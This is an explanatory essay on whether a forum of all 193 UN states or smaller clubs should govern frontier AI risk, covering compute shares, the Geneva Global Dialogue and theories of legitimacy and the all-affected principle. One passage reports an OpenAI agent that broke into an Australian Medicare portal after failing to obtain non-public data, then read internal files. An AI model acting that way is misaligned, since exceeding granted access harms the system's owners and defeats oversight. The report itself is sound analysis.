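# What universal membership gains and costs for frontier AI risk governance

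## Where frontier AI is built and which forums claim to govern it

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer how people develop and use AI. Most of it is national. Since about 2019 governments have also worked on it together, partly through the United Nations and partly through smaller groups, and this work sped up sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments' joint work has involved a recurring disagreement over whether all 193 UN member states should help set the rules for the most powerful AI systems, or whether the few states whose companies build them should do so alone, at least at first.

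Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system can leave the frontier without changing when a better one comes out. Frontier AI risk is the possibility of severe harm that could cross borders, caused by these systems through misuse (such as designing a pathogen), accidents, or loss of human control. Much of what governments discuss under the heading of AI, from biased hiring software to unequal access to the technology, falls outside that definition.

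A body has universal membership if every state may join it, even if some do not take part. The UN is the main example. A club forum, such as the G7 group of rich democracies or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), selects its members or limits their number. A dialogue between two governments is the smallest possible club.

### Which countries build frontier AI

The United States and China produce most of the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Companies made 87 of the year's 95 models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42 of those.

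The count rests on a list that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, compiles by hand. Epoch includes models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations, so a notable model need not be a frontier one, and the list is not exhaustive. A model whose authors work in two countries counts for both. A minor release also counts as much as a flagship, so 50 against 30 is a poor guide to who is ahead. The lag in test scores is a better one. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. No third country has a comparable claim to the frontier. The commentator Dror Poleg added up the estimated processing power behind the frontier models in Epoch's database and found that the United States and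 China account for nearly all of it.

That processing power, or compute, is the other common yardstick. Engineers often count it in operations (FLOP), and researchers can try to trace it because it depends on physical chips in buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the most recent estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs and production records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63% for each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

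Many chips are smuggled into China, and customs records are a poor way to count them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" reached China illegally by the end of 2025. This unit measures chips by their computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock but would be roughly a third of China's. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, and a count by location assigns those chips to the country that hosts them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates this rented capacity at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of 4.6 million available to China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report.

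The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. All Chinese companies combined own just over 5%, less than any one of those five. Epoch excluded smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity from the Chinese figure, which may explain part of the difference from the 10% above.

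An older estimate, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gave the United States about 75% and China 15% of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters in its dataset. The UN's scientific panel on AI used the same split in July 2026 for the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The split covers only clusters that researchers have found, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's cluster data, warned that the Chinese part should be treated as a lower bound because so little is public. In the same data, Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, have what Epoch AI calls "marginal roles".

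Electrical power is another measure. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates that the United States had 67% of the power capacity of AI-oriented data centres in 2024 and projects 73% for 2030, when the ten largest national markets would hold 93%. These figures also cover only sites identified as AI-oriented. Counting data centres of every kind is misleading because a small server hall counts the same as a campus the size of a town. Stanford HAI's count gives the United States 5,427 and puts Germany (529) and Britain (523) ahead of China (449).

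These sources are less independent than they seem. The Stanford model count, the Federal Reserve's chart and the chip estimates all draw on Epoch AI, so an error in Epoch's methods would affect most of them. The ranking looks safe, with the United States far ahead and China second. China's share is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 5% to 15% depending on what the researcher counts.

Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for frontier AI. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to customers and products outside the top frontier laboratories. A country could therefore host many chips and build no frontier model. Its government could still regulate those chips, which is one reason the location figures matter for governance.

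TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, so even a body open to all 193 member states would not include the government with the most direct authority over TSMC.

### Which forums claim a role

Dozens of bodies now discuss AI. The table lists the ones that matter most for frontier AI risk. In the table, "consensus" means that members adopt a text if none of them formally objects.

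| Forum | Members | How it decides | Does its output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each: a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often consensus in practice | No, apart from internal matters such as the UN budget |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 states, with companies, researchers and civil society attending | It discusses and does not legislate | No |
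| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who do not represent states | The experts agree on a report | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member | Its decisions bind all UN members |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Consensus | No |
| OECD | 38 states in 2025 | Consensus | Its "decisions" bind members; its AI principles are a "recommendation" and do not |
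| AI summit series | The states that each host invites | Each state chooses whether to sign the declaration | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members in 2024: nine states and the EU | Voluntary cooperation between the institutes | No |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Two states | Both must agree | No |

The right-hand column is nearly all "no", which fits Michal Natorski's argument in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that companies and campaign groups attend many of the meetings in international work on AI, but states control the agenda and the decisions, and they agree only on soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. The Security Council is formally an exception because it can bind every UN member, but only 15 states sit on it, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The two bodies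 in the table where every state has a seat can only recommend or discuss.

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, the newest of these universal bodies. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes it as the first time that "every country has a seat at the table of AI".

The United States and China, the leading states whose companies build frontier AI, have meanwhile each been gathering partners, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which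 China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. China presents the organization mainly as a way to share innovation, and neither initiative focuses mainly on frontier AI risk.

### The 118 states outside the clubs

The best-known measure of how many states the clubs leave out comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General convened the Body, and its members served in a personal capacity. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counts how many of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN each of the 193 member states had joined. Of these states, 118 had joined none, 68 had joined some, and seven had joined all of them (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

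The sample consisted of the OECD AI Principles and the G20 AI principles, both from 2019; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024; a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The Body chose prominent intergovernmental initiatives that spanned world regions, which excluded regional work such as the African Union's. The Body also excluded the UN's own texts, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which would have included almost every state. A state counted as a party if it had endorsed the document, but membership of the European Union or the African Union alone did not count.

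Because one of the seven texts is a G7 statement, only the seven G7 states could have joined all of them. The count does show that every G7 state also joined the other six. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but could not have joined all seven because it is not in the G7. Several G7 states, including Italy and Japan, build little frontier AI, so joining all seven is a better indicator of a state's wealth and alliances than of whether it trains the models.

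The count of states that joined none of the seven initiatives in the sample is more reliable. These 118 states include 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in the Asia and Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group. The total does not measure absence from talks on frontier AI risk, because some of the seven, such as the OECD and G20 principles, deal with AI in general. The Bletchley Declaration does focus on frontier AI, and 28 states signed it, leaving out 165 UN members.

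The figure is also out of date, because the Global Dialogue now gives all 118 countries a forum. The Advisory Body had expected its analysis to become outdated "within months". Yet in October 2025, after the General Assembly had voted to create the Dialogue, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still used the number for countries outside "any significant" international effort. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, makes a looser claim that has held up better, that over 100 countries have "no meaningful voice" in AI governance. Whether a seat in Geneva amounts to a meaningful voice is a matter of judgement.

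The debate about universal membership grows out of this mismatch. Few states can act on frontier AI. The companies that build it answer to these states' laws, most of the chips are on their territory, and the two leading states can veto any binding Security Council decision. But every state is exposed to the risks, since an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control would spread across borders. A small forum can leave out most of the people at risk, while a universal one gives a say, and under consensus a veto, to governments with no frontier developer to restrain. What does the world gain by including all 193 states, and how much does it lose in speed, strength of commitment and the developer states' willingness to take part?

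## What legitimacy universal membership gives, and what it does to the agenda

Supporters of a UN role in AI usually argue that universal membership brings legitimacy. In the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation, speaking for China and a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. In *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital complains that people in the Global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI but have had the least influence over the clubs' frameworks. Whether legitimacy makes the UN the better forum depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least three ways.

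### Fair procedure, good results and acceptance

A body may be legitimate because its procedure is fair, giving those who live under its rules a proper part in making them. It may be legitimate because of its results, if it deals with a problem better than anyone else would. Or people may accept it, believing that it has the right to make rules. Fairness and results bear on whether a body deserves its authority, while acceptance is a matter of what people believe, which surveys can measure.

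The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), distinguish an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right. To have the right, they argue, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, must not violate basic human rights, must do more good than the feasible alternatives, and must follow its own stated goals and procedures. It must also be open enough for outsiders to criticise it and press for change. They do not think the consent of states is enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak ones may have little choice but to agree.

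The UN is not legitimate under this test just because all its members consented to join. A club that reduced frontier AI risk far more effectively could have a stronger claim, at least on the condition about benefits.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal put more weight on procedure in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They object to judging AI governance only by whether it avoids bad outcomes. They argue that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of it. That counts against both the clubs and a universal forum whose members include dictatorships.

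### From a seat to obedience

Many defenders of the UN make a further claim, that states will obey rules better if everyone helped to write them. The G77 statement has a version of it: AI governance "cannot succeed" if only the most technologically capable shape it. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. A state has a reason to obey rules if it had a fair part in making them.
2. A universal forum gives every state a fair part, while a club gives one only to its members.
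3. So the rules of a universal forum give more states a reason to obey.
4. States tend to act on this reason, even when a rule is costly and nobody can force them.
5. So states will obey the rules of a universal forum better than those of a club.

A universal forum can give every state a fair part without representing all people, because each seat belongs to a government and many governments are unelected. A citizen of a dictatorship may have no more say over her country's statement in Geneva than over one that the G7 adopts. This is not a reason to prefer smaller clubs, however. The elected leaders of the G7 answer to their own voters, who have little reason to care what an AI accident would do in Ghana. Even a government that rules badly may speak up for interests it shares with its population, such as public health.

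The evidence that states act on their belief in a body's legitimacy is indirect. For *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied what people read about the procedures and performance of international bodies, then asked how much confidence they had in those bodies. Both affected confidence. Fewer of these qualities made a difference for security bodies, and especially for climate bodies, than for economic ones, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to frontier AI.

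*The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), by the same researchers and Soetkin Verhaegen, compares citizens with elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Elites, meaning people in leading positions in politics and society, had more confidence in international organisations on average than ordinary citizens. The public may therefore be less enthusiastic about the UN than delegates are.

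Evidence specific to AI is thinner. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They asked whom the researchers trusted to shape AI in the public interest. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. They answered in 2019, before the UN had an AI forum for them to judge.

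None of these surveys asked people to choose between a forum of 193 states and a smaller club for governing frontier AI. They also didn't measure compliance, and a government can ignore the rules of a body its public trusts.

A larger gap in the argument is that rules on frontier AI would mostly have to restrain companies in the United States and China, whose governments would have a place in any serious club anyway. Adding other members gives these two governments no new share in the decision and may make them less willing to accept it. The American record, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, suggests that the breadth of a forum's membership doesn't determine whether the United States supports it. Washington endorsed two club agreements, the OECD principles in 2019 and the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and led a General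 Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Under the second Trump administration it drew back from both clubs and the UN, and in 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, another club forum.

A universal text would also have to win acceptance inside each country. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that legal legitimacy arises within each political community, through its own institutions, and that no single global design can win recognition everywhere. People need rules to come from bodies they already regard as authoritative and in terms they recognise, and they need a way to challenge decisions. A UN declaration provides little of this until national institutions take it up.

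So the argument is strongest for states outside the clubs. A universal forum plausibly makes them more willing to accept a rule, which would matter if frontier AI development spread to their territory. The argument gives much less reason to expect developer states to behave better.

### Who came to Geneva

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gives some evidence on how fair the procedure is in practice. Accounts of attendance differ widely. The United Nations now counts delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural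 UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

By the UN's own figure, at least 30 of the 193 member states sent no delegation. Even so, the meeting reached far beyond the members of the seven earlier initiatives. If every absent state had been among the 118 that had joined none of them, more than 80 of those 118 would still have attended.

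The United States took part only at working level, according to Tanner and colleagues. A White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, refer to the "absence of the United States", but they also describe Washington as "outside of or peripheral to" the event, which is closer to Tanner and colleagues' account.

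Countries had equal seats but not an equal capacity to use them. At a preparatory meeting in New York in April, the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could send representatives. Civil society participants also had difficulties. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote together, found women and Indigenous Peoples insufficiently represented and direct exchange with governments limited. The coalitions asked the organisers to help participants, especially those from the Global South, get visas.

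On the eve of the meeting, two of the five coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy (Lean 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). Afterwards they joined in calling the Dialogue "a welcome beginning", though with a long list of corrections. This is modest evidence that a universal forum can win some acceptance from people who reject the existing arrangements.

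### What governments wanted to talk about

Consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Aneja and Gupta report that over half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. According to the UN's opening-day announcement, carried by IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning the skills, institutions, equipment and money a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first.

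Governments differed from most of those who wrote in, which gives some empirical support to the objection that states are not peoples. It is far from proof, because the contributors chose themselves, and campaign groups, like governments, do not necessarily represent whole populations. Safety also covers more than frontier AI risk, including fraud, biased systems and harm to children, so a group could rank it first without having loss of human control in mind.

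The speeches in Geneva followed the governments' ranking. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns looked for a shared understanding of the problem in the national and group statements. They found that access to AI technology and the ability to govern it was a recurring theme, which they think suits the UN's development work and could produce commitments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights, but the statements of the G77, Türkiye, Japan and a group of states promoting AI capacity-building did not. The speakers also said little about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security.

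Uruguay mentioned human rights in its own statement but not in the one it read out for the G77. A statement that must suit a large group can leave out points that some members would make on their own.

The G77 statement described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and proposed four areas of work:

- permanent capacity-building;
- voluntary financing for it;
- practical partnerships through the Dialogue;
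- better coordination among UN bodies.

It endorsed safe AI and human oversight in general terms but had nothing specific on pathogens, cyberattacks or systems that escape control.

The co-chairs' list of areas of agreement is similar. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise and its wider effects on society, the divides between countries, human rights with particular attention to children, and the need for cooperation that no single government can replace. The list does not mention frontier AI risk. It is the co-chairs' interpretation of two days of discussion, and governments did not negotiate it line by line.

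### A fairer agenda and a thinner one

For a government with few AI specialists and no regulator, gaining the means to use and supervise AI is a reasonable priority. A club of rich states might never have put the subject at the centre of a meeting, and it is hard to justify leaving it out merely because the United States and China do not have the problem. *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, published by Tech Policy Press, goes further and treats capacity-building as the foundation of AI governance. The argument has some merit, since a state without trained regulators cannot enforce even a good safety rule.

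But the capacity to regulate AI is different from the capacity to build or buy more of it, and the G77 wants both. Aneja and Gupta criticise the assumption that more access is always desirable. They note that the Dialogue put opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights in its order of themes, and that it paid little attention to frontier companies' role in creating harms. In the civil society read-out, the five coalitions asked for bans or moratoria on AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but the co-chairs did not include this frontier risk demand in their list.

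Inclusion probably took some attention away from frontier risk in Geneva, but the loss is easy to exaggerate because neither developer state, China or the United States, seems to have been pressing for the subject. China shared the G77's statement, and the American adviser talked about adoption and growth. The smaller forums were not making up for the lost attention that summer either. According to Tanner and colleagues, child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure dominated the AI discussions at the G7 summit in June. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns add that the Dialogue does not replace the smaller forums, so a state that wants to discuss loss of control can still do so there.

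The UN's own scientific panel, by contrast, warned in its preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Several specialists at a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The report also documented how concentrated computing power and expertise are, and the G77 cited it as confirmation of what developing countries had been saying, which suggests that governments can use whichever parts of shared evidence suit them.

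### Whether a fair procedure can stand in for results

Even with universal membership, a forum has a weak claim to govern a dangerous technology if it changes nothing. Tech Policy Press warned before the meeting that the Dialogue could become an event that is "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance". Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, a more sympathetic observer, argues in the center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder.

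The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, which shows that governments accept it as a place to talk. That consensus is weak evidence that they would accept rules from it, because the Dialogue cannot make rules.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* says the Dialogue's legitimacy depends partly on the prospect of concrete outcomes, and describes how they might come about. The summaries from Geneva and New York are to feed into talks among governments on common priorities for AI governance. Those talks will inform a review, between October 2027 and August 2028, of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement among UN members that led to the Dialogue. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any session after New York.

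## Whether every state is owed a voice on catastrophic AI risk

Governments may owe one another a seat even in a forum that achieves little. If people have a right to a say over decisions that could kill them, then leaving them out wrongs them, even if a smaller group would write better rules. Diplomats appeal to a similar idea. Before the Geneva meeting, Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair of the Global Dialogue, included the "ability to influence the standards that will affect everyone" in a list of what divides countries on AI, the Hindustan Times reported. Philosophers call the idea behind such claims the all-affected principle, and they disagree about whether it is true.

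### Affected or subjected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). Fung and Gray quote an older version by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it only to governments, holding that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. The rival all-subjected principle gives a say to the people a government has the authority to command and coerce.

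Within one country the two principles pick out nearly the same electorate, but they give different results when a decision affects people across a border. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of the Danes who live across the water from nuclear plants on Sweden's south coast. Swedish safety law does not bind them, so the all-subjected principle gives them no say, though they would understandably like one. He also imagines an American referendum on where to test a nuclear bomb. Fallout from a test over Nevada would kill Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test near the southern border into Mexico. Every American citizen has a vote, and the majority choose the border, but the Mexicans who would die have no vote.

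An American or Chinese law on testing AI systems does not bind a farmer in Peru, but a pathogen designed with one of those systems could infect her. Any argument for giving her a say in that law has to start from the all-affected principle, which is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser extends the other principle to international bodies. She had defended the all-affected principle but gave it up in *Scales of Justice* (2008), partly because almost everything affects almost everyone. She argued instead that everyone subject to the same governance structure has standing, and she counted bodies such as the World Trade Organization among these structures. On her view, the Peruvian farmer gains a claim once some body makes rules on AI that govern her country. An agreement in which the United States and China restrain only their own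 companies gives her no claim, however much it affects her.

### From risk to a seat

The argument for a universal voice has five steps:

1. Developing or releasing a frontier AI system may cause a catastrophe that reaches people in any country.
2. People have a claim to a say over decisions that expose them to such a risk.
3. So everyone has a claim to a say over these decisions.
4. A state can exercise that claim for the people who live in it.
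5. So every state has a claim to a say.

Step 1 depends heavily on how much risk the word "may" implies. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) notes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Nobody owes the world a vote on that, but a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is different, because it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström doubts that such a calculation can settle a moral question alone, but he thinks it deserves serious weight. He puts the risk from AI in double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute. The argument holds at much lower risks, provided they are well above those of ordinary life.

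How much risk is acceptable depends partly on values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of AI's benefits, and gave 2% as his own. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 of them (0.98^35). People will choose different limits, and a company that goes ahead with a risky model imposes its choice on everyone.

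Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that technical expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still have more influence than others, provided they gain it through persuasion. If this is right, the skill of American and Chinese engineers is a reason for other governments to listen to them, but it does not justify excluding those governments from decisions about catastrophic AI risk.

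### Deciding who counts as affected

In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan raised a logical objection to the principle in step 2. Before the affected people can vote on an issue, somebody has to decide who they are. If that decision should be democratic too, the people affected by it should make it, and somebody must first identify them, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that Whelan has mistaken a factual question for a political one. Finding out whom a policy affects takes evidence of its consequences and a theory of people's interests, but no vote. He adds that the regress has an obvious end anyway, when everybody is included.

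If step 1 is true, the regress ends immediately for frontier AI, because a system beyond human control would threaten everyone. Someone still has to assess the risk, though, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to find it negligible. An independent assessment that every government can read would help, even from a body that cannot make rules, such as the UN's scientific panel.

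A second difficulty is deciding who counts as "affected". If only those whom a decision actually affects may vote on it, nobody can identify the voters until the vote is over, because who is affected depends on which option wins. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. Since almost anything could be put on the agenda, he concludes that the principle would ideally mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this is impossible and proposes instead a body of international law under which people could claim compensation for effects on their interests.

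Goodin's reasoning offers defenders of a universal forum only limited support. It gives the whole world a say over frontier AI, but also over American interest rates and elections. A Latin American friend of Dahl's once suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in the United States. Someone who rejects that idea needs a narrower principle. Fung and Gray describe one that covers only particularly important or fundamental interests, which surely include staying alive. Such a principle would support a universal say on catastrophic risk without supporting one on AI governance in general. *The Right to AI* (2025) goes further and argues for public input on systems that shape loans, university admissions and political content. But those effects fall mostly within one society, so a national parliament can deal with them.

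### When being affected is not enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave a famous counterexample to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will profoundly affect all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Some decisions belong to one person, however much they affect others, and an AI company might say the same about its products.

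Nozick's rejected suitors, however, had no claim to what they lost, whereas someone who dies in an engineered pandemic had a claim to her life. His example does not refute the all-affected principle if the principle covers only interests that people have a right to see protected. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related criticism that people who argue for global democracy from this principle do not say clearly enough what is wrong with being affected.

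If the principle rests on rights, it is less clear why anyone needs a vote. The political theorist Joseph Carens, as Fung and Gray summarise him, thinks the most important questions about immigration concern what governments should decide, not who takes part. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI, basing a duty to regulate it on the right to life. On such a view, if the United States and China made their companies' AI safe, they would have given the Peruvian farmer what they owed her, even if nobody had consulted Peru.

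This objection is harder to answer than Nozick's. One reply is that governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so there is no agreed standard of protection for a club to meet on everyone's behalf. Another is that the farmer cannot vote out an American or Chinese government that fails to protect her. Neither reply shows that she must have a vote, but they support something closer to what Fung and Gray call a "democratic tripwire". On this view, harm to people who had no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate, which may reveal that the real wrong was a violation of their rights.

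David Miller, a British political theorist, objects to enlarging the electorate at all. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), he argues that democracy works best within peoples whose members trust and identify with one another, and that humanity as a whole lacks these bonds. Anna Stilz, whose chapter Fung and Gray summarise, argues that giving outsiders influence over a self-governing group can undermine its self-determination, and that people may lack the information and media they need to use their voice well on a global scale.

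These objections apply to a world electorate, but the UN's members are governments, each of which claims to speak for a separate people. Miller's view even helps explain step 4, which the all-affected principle can't explain on its own because it concerns persons rather than states. If peoples have a right to govern themselves, a people can object through its government when a foreign company puts its survival at risk. But this supports only a right to negotiate, and Miller would be as troubled by a majority of other states outvoting the United States as by the reverse.

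### A breached portal and a suspended model

In 2026 the decisions of American companies and officials affected other countries in two different ways. The first was an intrusion on 18 June by an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low.

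OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

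A minor breach is weak evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe anywhere, but better evidence that a company's choices about testing can lead to a breach of a foreign government's systems that nobody there hears about for twelve weeks. Australia already belonged to the clubs, having signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but this brought it no earlier warning. It got an apology because it has a parliament that can hold an inquiry and a market that OpenAI values. A poorer state might have received only the email. In August, Australia lacked information more than it lacked a vote on how OpenAI trains its models. Its government is now considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

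In the second case, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable the models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter cited national security without giving details. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It described the flaws it had seen exposed as minor, though it has an interest in saying so. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Access had returned by early July.

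Foreign customers had no part in that decision. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in his country as well as in the United States and linked the suspension to technological sovereignty, according to the Estonian magazine Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Yet a British company that loses access to a chatbot looks much like Nozick's suitor. It may have a complaint about its contract, but it has no general right to use an American product.

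The customers' case looks better under the all-subjected principle. The order singled people out by nationality, and some of them were living in the United States under its laws without a vote there. But it legally bound Anthropic, not its users, so whether they were subject to it is debatable. No American rule governed Australia's officials, but the agent entered their system. The Medicare breach is therefore the better case for a say based on risk, while the suspension mostly shows how dependent other countries have become.

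### Shares in proportion to stakes

Having a claim to a say does not settle how large the say should be. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the choice between the options affects their interests. Equal votes are therefore right when stakes are roughly equal. The principle gives some power to everyone with a stake and none to anyone else. They note that real elections already use unequal weights, giving insiders one vote each and outsiders none. Because many issues now have worldwide consequences, they think their principle calls for "some kind of world government".

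A simple theorem supports weighting people's votes by their stakes in a decision. Suppose each option has a numerical value for each person, which may count gains to badly off people for more. When people choose between two options, each votes for the one that is better for them, and the weight of the vote is the difference between the two values. The votes for an option then add up to everything its supporters would gain, and the votes against it to everything its opponents would lose. So the option with more weighted votes always has the higher total value.

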